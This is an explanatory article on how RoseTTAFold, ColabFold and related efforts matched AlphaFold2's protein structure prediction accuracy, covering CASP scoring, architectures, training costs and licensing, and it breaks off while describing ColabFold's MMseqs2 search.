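# How groups outside DeepMind matched AlphaFold2: RoseTTAFold, ColabFold, OpenFold and ESMFold

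## AlphaFold2's result at CASP14 and what outsiders were told about it

AlphaFold2 is a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, built it and entered it in CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind assessment that research groups have used since 1994 to compare such predictors. AlphaFold2 beat every other entry by a wide margin. Groups elsewhere set out to match it almost at once, and over the next few years they produced RoseTTAFold, ColabFold, OpenFold and ESMFold, among others. DeepMind's disclosures up to that point determined what each group could attempt.

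### What it means to predict a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and each link is called a residue. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can easily read a protein's sequence from DNA, but determining a single structure by experiment takes months to years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper that describes AlphaFold2. DeepMind's announcement of its result, *AlphaFold* (2020), reported that the main public database of protein sequences held about 180 million entries in late 2020, while the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimental structures, held about 170,000.

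A structure predictor takes one protein's amino acid sequence and returns coordinates for its atoms. It can't try every possible shape, because a typical protein has 10^300 of them, according to one estimate from 1969. Simulating the physics of folding has proved too computationally demanding, even for moderately sized proteins. The methods that work get most of their information from evolution instead.

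Related proteins in different species descend from a common ancestor, and they usually keep the same fold while their sequences drift apart. A multiple sequence alignment (MSA) stacks these relatives under the protein of interest, so that corresponding residues stand in one column. Here are twelve columns from an alignment that Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2023), in *OpenProteinSet*, use as an illustration:

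```
PEPDWSNTVPVN
PEPDWSHTVPVN
PEPDMSHLVIVN
PEPDMTNLVPVN
PNPDMSHLVPAN
```

Each letter is an amino acid, and the top row is the protein whose structure we want to know. Some columns never change, which often means that a mutation there is harmful. The fifth and eighth columns change together. Where the fifth letter is W, the eighth is T, and where the fifth is M, the eighth is L. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein often vary together because a mutation in one spoils the fit until the other changes to match. Correlated columns therefore suggest which amino acids are in contact, and with enough contacts a program can work out the fold. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* explains that the first AlphaFold, in 2018, already used these correlations.

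Five sequences are too few to show that two positions are in contact. The top two rows may share both letters because they are closely related. Distinguishing contacts from shared ancestry takes many diverse sequences. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis is more than two decades old but lacked data until sequencing became cheap. Proteins with few known relatives are still hard to predict. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold2's accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, while going beyond about 100 brings only small gains.

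### How CASP and CAMEO keep the test blind

Any group can train on everything in the PDB, so a model may score well on PDB structures only because it has seen them before. CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded in 1994, avoids this problem by testing predictions against unpublished structures. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose structures experimentalists have only just solved or are about to solve. Competing groups receive the sequences and submit predictions, which assessors compare with the experimental structures. The hardest targets are the free-modelling ones, for which no known structure of a related protein is usable as a template. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* reports that accuracy on moderately difficult targets improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, while the difficult ones stayed out of reach.

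CASP takes place only every two years, but a group that thinks it has caught up can test its method between rounds through CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model Evaluation). CAMEO tests prediction servers blind on structures as experimentalists submit them to the PDB, so a new method can collect several dozen scored targets in about a month. It ranks only the servers that take part, so it leaves out models that their owners keep in-house.

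Groups also score their models on old CASP and CAMEO targets after the structures are public. These comparisons are no longer blind, but they can still be fair, provided the training data predate the targets' release and nobody tuned the method on those structures.

### The scores

The obvious way to measure error is to lay the prediction over the true structure and take the root-mean-square distance between matching atoms (RMSD). The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-millionth of a millimetre; a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. RMSD has a well-known fault, which is that one badly placed loose end can swamp an otherwise excellent prediction. Yang Zhang and Jeffrey Skolnick published the TM-score in 2004, and it limits the damage that any one residue can do:

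TM-score = max of (1/L) × Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²)

d₀ = 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8

Here L is the number of residues in the true protein, and dᵢ is the distance between residue i in the prediction and the same residue in the experimental structure. The sum runs over all residues that the two structures share, and the maximum is over all ways of laying one structure on the other. The distance scale d₀ grows with the length of the protein, so long proteins do not score worse just for being long.

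For a protein of 150 residues, d₀ is 1.24 times the cube root of 135, less 1.8, or about 4.6 Å. A residue in exactly the right place counts 1, one that is 4.6 Å off counts a half, and one that is twice as far off counts a fifth. If a model places 120 of the residues within 0.9 Å of their true positions but the last 30 are off by 13.7 Å, the RMSD on that superposition is 6.2 Å. That looks like a failed prediction, but four-fifths of it is right, which the TM-score of 0.79 reflects better. As a rule of thumb, two structures with a TM-score above 0.5 have the same fold.

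CASP's main score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". It is the average of the percentages of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions. The 150-residue example scores 80. CASP computes the score on domains, the parts of a chain that fold as separate units. Moult informally considers a score of about 90 competitive with experiment.

The lDDT (local distance difference test) needs no superposition. It measures the fraction of distances between atoms within 15 Å of each other in the true structure that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, again averaging the four fractions. A model that gets two domains right but packs them together wrongly loses little of its score. The variant lDDT-Cα uses a single backbone atom per residue. Papers report lDDT on a scale of either 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.

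pLDDT is the model's estimate of its own lDDT-Cα at each residue, and it serves as a confidence score when the true structure is unknown. Jumper and colleagues checked it on 10,795 recent protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76 with the actual lDDT-Cα. It is therefore useful for deciding which parts of a prediction to trust, but a high pLDDT is no substitute for testing the prediction against experiment.

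These scores can't be converted into one another. A TM-score of 0.92 is not equivalent to a GDT_TS of 92, so a group that wants to show it has matched AlphaFold2 has to use the same score on the same targets.

### The result of 30 November 2020

CASP lifted the embargo on its press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), at 15:30 GMT on 30 November, the first day of the CASP14 conference, which the pandemic had moved online. AlphaFold2's median GDT_TS was 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on the free-modelling targets.

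AlphaFold2's lead over the other teams was as striking as its score. Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* reported that there were around 100 of them. Measured on the best-fitting 95% of each domain, AlphaFold2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. CASP also ranks groups by adding up how far each stands above the average on every target. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* gives these totals as 244.0 for AlphaFold2 and 92.1 for the runner-up, BAKER, the entry from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington.

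AlphaFold2's accuracy at CASP14 held up on a larger set of proteins. DeepMind's CASP14 analysis covered only 87 domains, and those targets might have happened to suit the method. Jumper and colleagues later ran AlphaFold2 on 3,144 chains that had entered the PDB after the training cut-off and had no close template. The median error was 1.46 Å, measured over whole chains, where mistakes in how domains pack together also count.

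### How AlphaFold2 works and what it cost to train

The inputs are the sequence, its MSA and, where they exist, a few templates. The network turns these into two tables. One has a row for each sequence in the alignment and a column for each residue. The other, the pair table, has a cell for every pair of residues, where the network builds up information about their positions relative to each other.

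A stack of 48 blocks called the Evoformer then refines both tables. In each block, the network uses the alignment table to update the pair table, since columns that vary together are evidence about pairs, and uses the pair table to adjust how it reads the alignment. This mixing relies on attention, the mechanism behind large language models, in which the network computes how much each element should draw from every other. The Evoformer also revises the entry for each pair using the other two sides of every triangle that contains it, because the distances in a triangle constrain one another. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A cannot be 20 Å from C.

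The structure module turns the result into coordinates. It treats each residue as a small rigid body that can move independently of its neighbours. All residues start with the same position and orientation, and the module moves and rotates them step by step into a fold, then adds the side chains. Finally, the network feeds its output back in and runs again, normally three more times. DeepMind calls this recycling, and it improves accuracy markedly for little extra training time.

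Training used 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. A first stage on fragments of 256 residues took about a week, and fine-tuning on fragments of 384 residues took about four more days. The full procedure needs two such runs. Jumper and colleagues first trained a model mainly on the PDB and used it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences without known structures. They then trained the final model from scratch on a mixture in which three-quarters of the examples came from those predictions. This method, called self-distillation, raised accuracy considerably. Two runs of about eleven days each take about three weeks, which probably explains why DeepMind said "a few weeks" in November 2020.

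In the same announcement, DeepMind equated the hardware with 100 to 200 GPUs and called the computation relatively modest by the standards of large models. That was fair, and it mattered to groups that wanted to match AlphaFold2, because a well-funded university lab could hope to get access to that much hardware. But the figure covers only the training of the finished design, not the failed experiments from the four years DeepMind had by then spent on AlphaFold.

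### What DeepMind disclosed, and when

The announcement of 30 November gave the broad idea (an attention-based network that works on an alignment and on pairs of residues), the hardware and a simple diagram. It promised a paper "in due course". It also said that the system needed days to determine a structure, and that remained the outside world's impression for months. DeepMind then presented the method at the conference, which ended on 4 December. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five advances that the Baker group took away from it:

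1. The network starts from the alignment itself. Earlier methods had started from statistics computed from it.
2. Attention replaces convolution, an operation that mixes only neighbouring cells of a table, so residues far apart in the sequence can influence each other directly.
3. Two tracks, one for the sequence and one for the map of distances between residues, pass information back and forth.
4. A further network refines the atomic coordinates directly. It is equivariant, which means that if its input is rotated or shifted, its output rotates or shifts in the same way.
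5. Training runs end to end: the error in the final coordinates adjusts every parameter, all the way back to the input.

This gave specialists a good deal to go on, but far from enough to reproduce the system. The list omitted triangle updates, recycling and self-distillation. Tests that Jumper and colleagues published, in which they removed components, showed that the accuracy depended on many different mechanisms.

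DeepMind published its method in *Nature* on 15 July 2021, seven and a half months after the CASP14 result and on the same day that *Science* published the Baker group's own network, RoseTTAFold. The paper had a 61-page supplement on the architecture and training, according to *Publications, GitHub code and database*, a page of course notes from the Flemish research institute VIB. DeepMind also put the inference code, which runs the trained model, and the weights, the numbers the network had learned, on GitHub. The paper also corrected the impression about speed. Since CASP14, DeepMind had found that it could drop a computationally heavy averaging step with almost no loss of accuracy. One model now needed about a minute on a single GPU for a protein of 384 residues, once the alignment was ready.

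A week later, on 22 July, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) presented predictions for nearly all human proteins. Decades of experiments had covered 17% of the residues in them. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) made these and other predictions free to download in the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database. It held about 350,000 predictions that summer, according to The Medicine Maker's *human proteins now free with no ads*. In July 2022 DeepMind extended the collection to nearly every catalogued protein. By September 2026 the total had passed 260 million, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. The database was enough for many biologists, who could look up a structure without running a predictor.

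Companies could use the predictions in the database commercially from 2021, under the terms in EMBL-EBI's *License and Disclaimer*. DeepMind had also released the inference code under a permissive licence, but the weights, which the code needs to make predictions, were for non-commercial use only. The old wording, in a copy of the files by Alvarez, *Merge branch 'deepmind:main' into main*, shows that the restriction also covered the output of DeepMind's browser notebook. DeepMind lifted the restriction in version 2.1.2, which changed the licence but not the weights, according to Google DeepMind's *Releases*. The documentation of OpenFold, an outside retraining of AlphaFold2, dates the licence change to January 2022.

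DeepMind did not release the code that trains AlphaFold2 or the alignments it had trained on. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, noted that both were missing from the official release, and Ahdritz and colleagues described the alignments as still unreleased in August 2023. An outsider could rebuild both, because the AlphaFold2 paper names every public database that went into the alignments, with version numbers, and its supplement describes the training procedure. But a careful search for the relatives of one protein can take several hours of computing, and AlphaFold2's training needed alignments for several hundred thousand proteins.

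With only the weights and inference code, a laboratory could use AlphaFold2 as released, but it could not retrain the network for a different task or find out which data its accuracy depended on. DeepMind could retrain it, and in October 2021 it published AlphaFold-Multimer, a version for predicting complexes of several proteins.

### Three meanings of catching up

"Matching AlphaFold2" can mean three different things. One is building an independent method of equal accuracy, without code or weights from DeepMind. The time this took is counted from 30 November 2020, when the accuracy to match became public. Independence is a matter of degree, because anyone who started after the conference knew that the problem could be solved and roughly what had worked.

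Another way to match AlphaFold2 is to retrain the published design. A group takes the architecture from the paper, writes the missing training code, rebuilds the training data and trains the network from random starting weights. Success shows that the description was complete enough to follow, but not that the group could have come up with the design. It also gives the group a model that it can alter. Nobody could begin this work in earnest before the paper was published on 15 July 2021.

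Another way to match AlphaFold2 is to run the model itself. Accuracy is hardly in question here, since the weights are DeepMind's own, as long as the alignments are about as good. The obstacle was equipment. *ColabFold* (Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues, 2022) reports that the sequence databases take up more than 2 terabytes, that searching them can take hours for a single protein, and that the model also needs a GPU with a large memory. Academic groups could start on this in July 2021 too, but companies had to wait for the new licence in January 2022.

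## RoseTTAFold: an independent network within about seven months

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had finished second to AlphaFold2 at CASP14, was the first outside group to come near it. The laboratory had entered trRosetta, a network that predicts distances and orientations between residues and leaves the folding to separate modelling software. AlphaFold2 suddenly made that approach look out of date. "It felt like I just lost my job," Minkyung Baek, a postdoctoral researcher at Baker's institute, recalled in Endpoints News' *'They have shown that this is not some impossible thing'*. Baek then led the work on trRosetta's successor, RoseTTAFold.

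The team had no paper or code to follow, only the conference talk, from which it took the five features listed earlier, and the diagram in DeepMind's announcement. According to Blopig's *AlphaFold 2 is here* (2021), that diagram was the best account of AlphaFold2 anyone outside DeepMind had until the *Nature* paper came out, and even experts in deep learning could only make educated guesses about the details. In an email that DP Tribune quoted, Baker wrote that the AlphaFold2 group had presented several new high-level concepts at CASP14 and that the Seattle team had started from them.

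By 15 May 2021, five and a half months after the CASP14 result, CAMEO was blind-testing a RoseTTAFold server. The final network took about four weeks to train, so if the server ran that version from the start, the team had settled the design by mid-April. The preprint went online on 15 June, six and a half months after the CASP14 result. *Science* published the paper a month later, on 15 July, the same day *Nature* published AlphaFold2's. RoseTTAFold worked by then but did not yet match AlphaFold2.

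### Twelve attempts at the architecture

Baek and colleagues had learned from the talk which parts AlphaFold2 had, but very little about how they fitted together. They therefore built and compared many networks, and their supplement gives results for twelve. They compared the networks mainly by contact accuracy. For a protein of L residues, they took the L contacts that the network predicted most strongly between residues far apart in the sequence, and counted how many were real. For networks that also produced coordinates, they reported the lDDT-Cα.

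| Network | Contact accuracy | lDDT-Cα |
|---|---|---|
| One track: hand-made alignment statistics, convolution | 54% | – |
| One track: network reads the alignment itself, convolution | 56% | – |
| One track: the same, with attention | 58% | – |
| Two tracks: first version | 54% | – |
| Two tracks: new route from pairs to alignment | 58% | – |
| Two tracks: new route from alignment to pairs as well | 60% | – |
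| Two tracks: related sequences share attention | 62% | – |
| Two tracks: the same, scaled up | 67% | – |
| Two tracks: the same, with a structure module at the end | 67% | 0.70 |
| Three tracks: structure updated before the other two agree | 64% | 0.68 |
| Three tracks: structure updated after they agree | 69% | 0.72 |
| Three tracks: the same, with a structure module at the end | 69% | 0.77 |

The fourth row best shows how much a team can learn from a conference talk. The team knew that AlphaFold2 had two tracks that exchange information, but its own first two-track network did no better than the older method of hand-made statistics and convolution, and worse than a single track with attention. The two-track design began to help only when the team found a good way to pass information from the pair table back to the alignment, which it regarded as AlphaFold2's most distinctive feature.

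The first version used cross-attention, which translation programs use to draw on the original sentence while producing the new one. In the better version, the pair table supplies the attention weights. If residues 12 and 80 appear close together in the table, the network uses residue 80 when it updates residue 12 in every sequence of the alignment. The team called this direct attention, and it added four percentage points.

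Scaling up the network added five, more than any other change to the two-track design. This gain is relevant to the team's explanations for falling short of AlphaFold2.

The third track was the team's own idea. AlphaFold2 does most of its work on the alignment and the pairs before it places any atoms. Baek and colleagues reasoned that having a rough structure earlier could help the network interpret both. Their best three-track network reached an lDDT-Cα of 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the two-track network with a structure module. The team attributes the gain to processing sequence, distances and coordinates together, and points out that the training sets were identical. Network size may also account for part of the gain, since the final three-track network has 130 million parameters and a two-track model mentioned in the supplement has 76 million.

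### How the finished network works

RoseTTAFold begins a prediction by searching public sequence databases for relatives of the protein. It starts with strict search criteria and loosens them step by step until it has found enough relatives. A second search finds up to ten templates. The searches take about an hour and a half. The network then turns the alignment and the templates into an alignment table and a pair table, much as AlphaFold2 does.

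Eight two-track blocks come first. In each one, the network:

1. Updates the alignment table with attention, both along each sequence and down each column. Related proteins should have similar structures, so all the sequences share one attention pattern along their length, and the network gives less weight to regions that align badly.
2. Extracts signs of coevolution from the alignment table and adds them to the pair table.
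3. Refines the pair table with attention along its rows and columns.
4. Uses the pair table to update the alignment table, by direct attention.

The second step is easiest to follow with letters, although the real network uses 32 learned features per position instead and weights the sequences. For any two columns of the alignment, a grid of 21 by 21 cells (20 amino acids plus a gap) records the frequency of each combination. In the fifth and eighth columns of the five-sequence alignment shown earlier, W occurs with T in two sequences and M with L in three, so those cells hold 0.4 and 0.6 and the other 439 are empty. If the two columns varied independently, W would also occur with L, and M with T, each about 24% of the time. Frequencies concentrated in a few cells suggest that the two positions are in contact, while spread-out frequencies suggest that they are largely unrelated.

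After the eighth block, the network predicts initial coordinates for three backbone atoms in each residue. Each of the next five blocks, which have three tracks, repeats the exchange between alignment and pairs, then shifts the atoms with an SE(3)-Transformer, an equivariant network that updates each residue using only its nearest neighbours in space. Information also flows back from the new structure to the alignment table through four attention maps, limited to residues within 8, 12, 16 and 20 Å of each other, respectively.

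DeepMind's talk pointed to a combination of components that worked, but the Baker laboratory built its own network largely from methods that were already public. The team adapted shared attention from a network called MSA Transformer, the coevolution step from CopulaNet, and a memory-saving form of attention from Performer, all of which other groups had described in 2020 or 2021. It also used the SE(3)-Transformer, which Fabian Fuchs and colleagues had published in 2020.

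### Training on pieces of proteins

The team was constantly short of GPU memory. A pair table for 500 residues has 250,000 cells, and the three-track network would not fit in memory with proteins that long. For any protein longer than 260 residues, the team trained on crops made of two separate stretches of the chain, 260 residues in all, so the network could still learn how distant parts of a chain pack together.

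To make a prediction, the network likewise runs on many crops, each made of two 150-residue segments, and averages the results, giving more weight to crops where its confidence is higher. This was more accurate than predicting the whole protein at once. Baek and colleagues suspected another memory limit was the reason. The network could take in only 1,000 aligned sequences at a time, though a search often finds more than 10,000, and each crop can use the 1,000 that cover it best.

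The training set held 208,659 protein chains that the PDB had released by 17 February 2020, sorted into 22,922 clusters of similar sequences. In each pass the network trained on one random chain per cluster. The team used only experimental structures and did not use self-distillation.

Training RoseTTAFold took about four weeks on eight V100 GPUs with 32 GB of memory each, or roughly 220 GPU-days. AlphaFold2's two training runs took 2,200 to 4,400 GPU-days by DeepMind's own conversion of its hardware into GPUs. The comparison is crude because DeepMind did not say what kind of GPU it had in mind, but AlphaFold2 probably used about ten to twenty times as much computing. Neither figure includes the experiments before the final run. Microsoft donated computing time on its Azure cloud service to the Baker laboratory.

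### Two ways to get coordinates

RoseTTAFold comes in two versions, which share the network but differ in the last step. The pyRosetta version passes the predicted distances and orientations to PyRosetta, the laboratory's established modelling software. PyRosetta folds the chain fifteen times from scratch, and DeepAccNet, a separate network that estimates a model's accuracy, helps to choose the best five. The results are complete structures with side chains. This version takes five minutes on a GPU and then an hour on 15 processor cores, and a GPU with 8 GB of memory is enough even for proteins of more than 400 residues.

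In the end-to-end version, a final SE(3)-Transformer generates the backbone directly. For proteins of fewer than 400 residues, this takes about ten minutes on an RTX 2080 gaming graphics card; longer proteins need a card with 24 GB of memory. This version is closer to AlphaFold2 in approach but was the less accurate of the two. The team blamed incomplete optimisation, again due to limited memory, and the absence of side chains, and expected the end-to-end version to catch up once both problems were solved.

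RoseTTAFold's ten minutes per prediction looked very fast in June 2021, when outsiders still thought that DeepMind needed days. A month later, DeepMind's paper reported that AlphaFold2 took about a minute.

### How close it came to AlphaFold2

On the CASP14 targets, both versions of RoseTTAFold scored higher on average than the laboratory's own second-placed entry and every other group's except DeepMind's. This test was not blind, because the structures were public by then, but the training data stopped before the round began. In the blind CAMEO test, between 15 May and 19 June 2021, RoseTTAFold came first among the servers compared on 69 targets of medium or high difficulty, ahead of Robetta (the laboratory's older server), IntFOLD6, SWISS-MODEL and a baseline that copies the best single template. AlphaFold2 was not included, so CAMEO shows that RoseTTAFold was the best server available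 to the public, but not how close it came to AlphaFold2.

Accounts differed on how close RoseTTAFold came to AlphaFold2. According to UW Medicine's press release, *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, the team "largely" recreated DeepMind's performance. The paper describes accuracies "approaching" DeepMind's. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who later helped to lead OpenFold, tweeted that the gains over trRosetta were impressive, "if not quite yet at AlphaFold2 level". Jim1348 (2021) copied the tweet into a forum post, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track network*, the day after the preprint appeared.

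The best numbers come from a third party, Mirdita and colleagues, who built ColabFold. They ran both networks on 91 domains from CASP14 and measured mean TM-scores of 0.754 for RoseTTAFold and 0.888 for AlphaFold2. On the free-modelling targets, the scores were 0.62 and 0.79. If every domain counted equally in the means, the scores on the remaining, easier domains were about 0.81 and 0.93.

The comparison was unequal because AlphaFold2 ran with its default settings, including templates, whereas RoseTTAFold had no templates and used alignments from ColabFold's faster search. Mirdita and colleagues also ran AlphaFold2 without templates on those same alignments. It scored 0.887 overall and 0.826 on the free-modelling targets, so the unequal conditions explain essentially none of the gap. On those targets, the hardest in the set, the gap widens from 0.17 to 0.21. The team had tuned its search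 on them, so the scores there may slightly overstate the search's quality, though both networks used its alignments. The scores may also understate what RoseTTAFold could do if the benchmark used the quicker route in ColabFold's RoseTTAFold notebook instead of the more accurate pyRosetta option.

An average of 0.754 is far above the 0.5 that usually marks a correct fold. RoseTTAFold typically predicted the overall shape correctly but was less accurate on the details, and it had not matched AlphaFold2.

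### Why it fell short

Baek and colleagues offered three possible reasons: hardware that limited the size of their models, differences in architecture or in the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), and DeepMind's heavier use of its network at prediction time. The first is plausible because the two-track network improved so much when scaled up. RoseTTAFold has 13 blocks, while AlphaFold2's main stack has 48. The 1,000-sequence limit probably reduced accuracy too. The team was testing a design that could use all the available sequences, and called the first results promising.

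The third reason proved wrong that summer, at least in the form the team had in mind, because AlphaFold2 did not need the averaging that had made its predictions so slow. Recycling did matter, and the Baker laboratory had come close to finding it. The team tried feeding predicted structures back in as templates, together with random subsets of the alignment. Some of the resulting structures were clearly better than the single-pass ones, but the team's accuracy estimator could not reliably identify them. The team also found that repeated passes through the final structure module improved a prediction, but unlike DeepMind, it did not build any such repetition into training.

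The second reason remains, and the *Nature* paper gave it considerable support. RoseTTAFold lacked triangle updates, recycling and self-distillation in the form AlphaFold2 used. Nobody has separated the effect of each from the effect of model size, which would require a larger RoseTTAFold trained with the original recipe.

### What the less accurate model was good for

Biologists need a model that is good enough for their purpose, even if it doesn't match AlphaFold2. The RoseTTAFold paper argues for the model's usefulness with examples where RoseTTAFold was good enough but trRosetta was not.

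The clearest evidence of RoseTTAFold's accuracy comes from X-ray crystallography. A diffraction experiment records the intensity of the scattered beams but not their phases, which crystallographers need to compute where the atoms are. In molecular replacement, they place a model of a similar structure in the crystal and use its phases. This works only if the model is already quite accurate. The team took four proteins that had good diffraction data but could not be solved using anything in the PDB. They solved all four with RoseTTAFold models, while models from trRosetta failed each time.

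The supplement shows how much difference accuracy made for glycine N-acyltransferase, a cattle enzyme. Crystallographers judge a model's placement by its log-likelihood gain, which measures how much better the placed model explains the data than a random arrangement of atoms. A gain of 60 or more for a single copy almost always means success, and a placement with a gain below 30 is likely to be wrong. The best related structure in the PDB reached only 11 even in the correct position, so a search could not have identified that position as correct. A full search with that structure found a wrong position that scored 22. The five RoseTTAFold models scored between 88 and 148. When the team gave less weight to atoms with larger predicted errors, the range rose to 117–188.

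The other three took more work. For a bacterial oxidoreductase, the first search misplaced one of the six molecules in the crystal's repeating unit, so the team had to extract a pair of molecules and search again. The team solved a bacterial surface protein only after splitting the models into two domains. The hardest was Lrbp, a protein secreted by a wood-rotting fungus, which has no detectable relative of known structure. Crystallographers had tried to solve it for four years. The standard RoseTTAFold models also failed, and the team solved it using models built on eight different versions of the alignment, with the least certain residues deleted.

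Success in all four cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the paper does not report how the team chose them or whether it tried others. Still, these were real problems on which several other predictors had failed, and a mean TM-score is a poor guide to whether a model will be useful for this kind of work.

The team also used RoseTTAFold to model 693 human protein domains that had no close relative of known structure. For 245 of them, the estimated lDDT was above 0.8, which corresponded to an average error of 2.6 Å on CASP14 targets. The team also modelled human G protein-coupled receptors, a family of membrane proteins that many drugs act on, in both their active and inactive states. A week after the *Science* paper, DeepMind published predictions for nearly the entire human proteome, which largely superseded this collection. The receptor models remained somewhat useful because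 DeepMind's database gave only one structure for each protein.

### Predicting complexes

Many proteins work only in combination with others. The usual way to model such a complex was to predict each protein separately and then dock them together as rigid bodies, but this goes wrong when a protein changes shape on binding. RoseTTAFold offered a way to predict the proteins together. To save memory, it had been trained on crops with a gap in the middle, so Baek and colleagues reasoned that it might treat two different proteins as two pieces of one chain. The only change they made was to add 200 to the residue numbers of the second protein. If the first has 150 residues, the second starts at number 351, and the network treats the jump as a break.

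RoseTTAFold predicted complexes surprisingly well for a network trained only on single chains. The team tested it on 68 pairs of proteins from the bacterium *E. coli* with known complex structures, and many of the predictions had a TM-score above 0.8 for the whole complex. A high TM-score did not guarantee accurate contacts between the subunits, however. For two subunits of the ATP synthase, the complex scored 0.81, but the contacts scored only 0.33, also on a scale from 0 to 1. Another pair scored 0.93 for its contacts but had a TM-score of 0.52. Results were better when the team could find more sequences for both partners, which suggests that the network was using coevolution between the two proteins.

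The Baker laboratory was ahead of DeepMind in predicting protein complexes. DeepMind published AlphaFold-Multimer in October 2021, three months after the *Science* paper. In the meantime, Mirdita and colleagues recount, Baek found that the same jump in residue numbers worked in AlphaFold2. An idea from RoseTTAFold therefore improved what people could do with DeepMind's model.

### Whether it hastened DeepMind's release

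In the months after CASP14, some researchers worried that DeepMind would keep its method largely to itself, according to a July 2021 news report carried by Starkville Daily News. The report said RoseTTAFold had at least partly resolved that concern. The university's press release said that scientists had waited months for access and that, "unlike DeepMind," the Seattle team had already made its method freely available. GeekWire noted that DeepMind's and the Seattle team's papers came out on the same day. The timing could suggest that one event caused the other.

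DeepMind gave a different account. In a statement printed by Fortune (2021), its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, presented the release as the first step in keeping a pledge to share the methods and give scientists broad, free access. The record partly supports him. In November 2020, DeepMind had promised a paper, though without a date. *Nature* received the manuscript on 11 May 2021, according to the published paper, five weeks before the RoseTTAFold preprint, so the preprint can't have prompted DeepMind to write its paper.

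RoseTTAFold could have affected other things, such as how quickly the paper came out after that or whether DeepMind released the weights along with the code. DeepMind may have known before June what the Baker laboratory was doing, since the field is small. But none of these reports quotes anyone at DeepMind or *Nature* saying that RoseTTAFold changed a decision. Hassabis had an obvious reason to stress the pledge, as the university did to stress its lead, so neither statement settles the question.

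RoseTTAFold's effect on access is easier to establish. Its public server was running before anyone outside DeepMind could use AlphaFold2. On publication, Baker's institute, the Institute for Protein Design (2021), announced that users had submitted more than 4,500 proteins to the server in about a month. RoseTTAFold's code was free for any use, but its weights were for non-commercial use only, as were AlphaFold2's, so companies gained less from either release than claims of free access suggested.

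### RoseTTAFold2

After AlphaFold2's paper was published, the Baker laboratory could see what it had missed. RoseTTAFold2 followed in May 2023, and boboviz (2023) posted its abstract to a forum for the laboratory's volunteers on 30 May, in *RosettaFold 2 released*. The new network uses three tracks throughout, whereas the original used them only in the last five blocks. It also takes three things from AlphaFold2, which SBGrid's *RoseTTAFold2* lists.

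RoseTTAFold2 uses a different loss, frame-aligned point error. The original RoseTTAFold was trained partly on the root-mean-square error of its coordinates, which a single badly placed tail can dominate. Frame-aligned point error aligns the prediction with the true structure at each residue's position and orientation, then measures how far the other atoms are from their true positions. It averages over all residues and caps large errors, so a misplaced tail has only a limited effect on the loss. RoseTTAFold2 also uses recycling during training, which the team had come close to doing in 2021, and trains on a distillation set of structures that AlphaFold2 predicted.

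The preprint *Efficient and accurate prediction of protein structure using RoseTTAFold2* reports accuracy equal to AlphaFold2's on single proteins and to AlphaFold-Multimer's on complexes. RoseTTAFold2 does this without triangle attention, the compute-heavy part of AlphaFold2's triangle updates, and without the special form of attention in AlphaFold2's structure module. The laboratory thus matched AlphaFold2 on its own benchmarks about two and a half years after CASP14.

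A three-track network could match AlphaFold2, so the three-track design did not explain why RoseTTAFold had fallen short. The training recipe looks like a better explanation, although the team changed several things at once and the preprint's results cannot show how much each change contributed.

RoseTTAFold2 is less independent of AlphaFold2 than the first RoseTTAFold. The team designed the first network from a DeepMind talk and trained it only on experimental structures. RoseTTAFold2 uses methods from DeepMind's paper and was trained partly on AlphaFold2's predictions, so some of its accuracy comes from AlphaFold2. The laboratory later extended RoseTTAFold to proteins bound to other molecules, in RoseTTAFold All-Atom and RosettaFold-3.

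## ColabFold: running AlphaFold2 free in a web browser

From 15 July 2021 anyone could download AlphaFold2, but its databases of more than 2 terabytes, its slow searches and its need for a large GPU kept most biologists from running it. DeepMind also offered a notebook for Google Colaboratory, a service that runs code in a web browser and lends logged-in users a GPU for free. To make the search manageable, the notebook used a much smaller environmental database. Environmental databases hold proteins whose genes researchers have read directly from samples such as soil or seawater, without growing the organisms. The notebook was less accurate than the full system, and its searches were still slow.

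On 15 August 2021, one month after DeepMind's release, Milot Mirdita, Sergey Ovchinnikov and Martin Steinegger presented ColabFold in a preprint. ColabFold runs in a Google notebook and uses DeepMind's weights, but it replaces DeepMind's search for related sequences with a much faster one on a shared server, so users need no databases of their own.

### From a pasted sequence to a structure

The user pastes a protein sequence into the notebook and runs it. The notebook sends the sequence to the server, which searches for related sequences with MMseqs2, a program that Steinegger and Johannes Söding published in 2017.

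AlphaFold2's own search programs, HMMER and HHblits, score the query against every entry in a database. MMseqs2 computes full alignments only for proteins that pass an initial test. It keeps an index of all the short words (runs of a few amino acids) in the database and looks up words similar to those in the query. A database protein passes only if two words match at the same offset. For example, if the word at position 10 of the query matches position 50 of a database protein, and the word at position 25 matches position 65, both matches are shifted by 40, which suggests that the two proteins align there.

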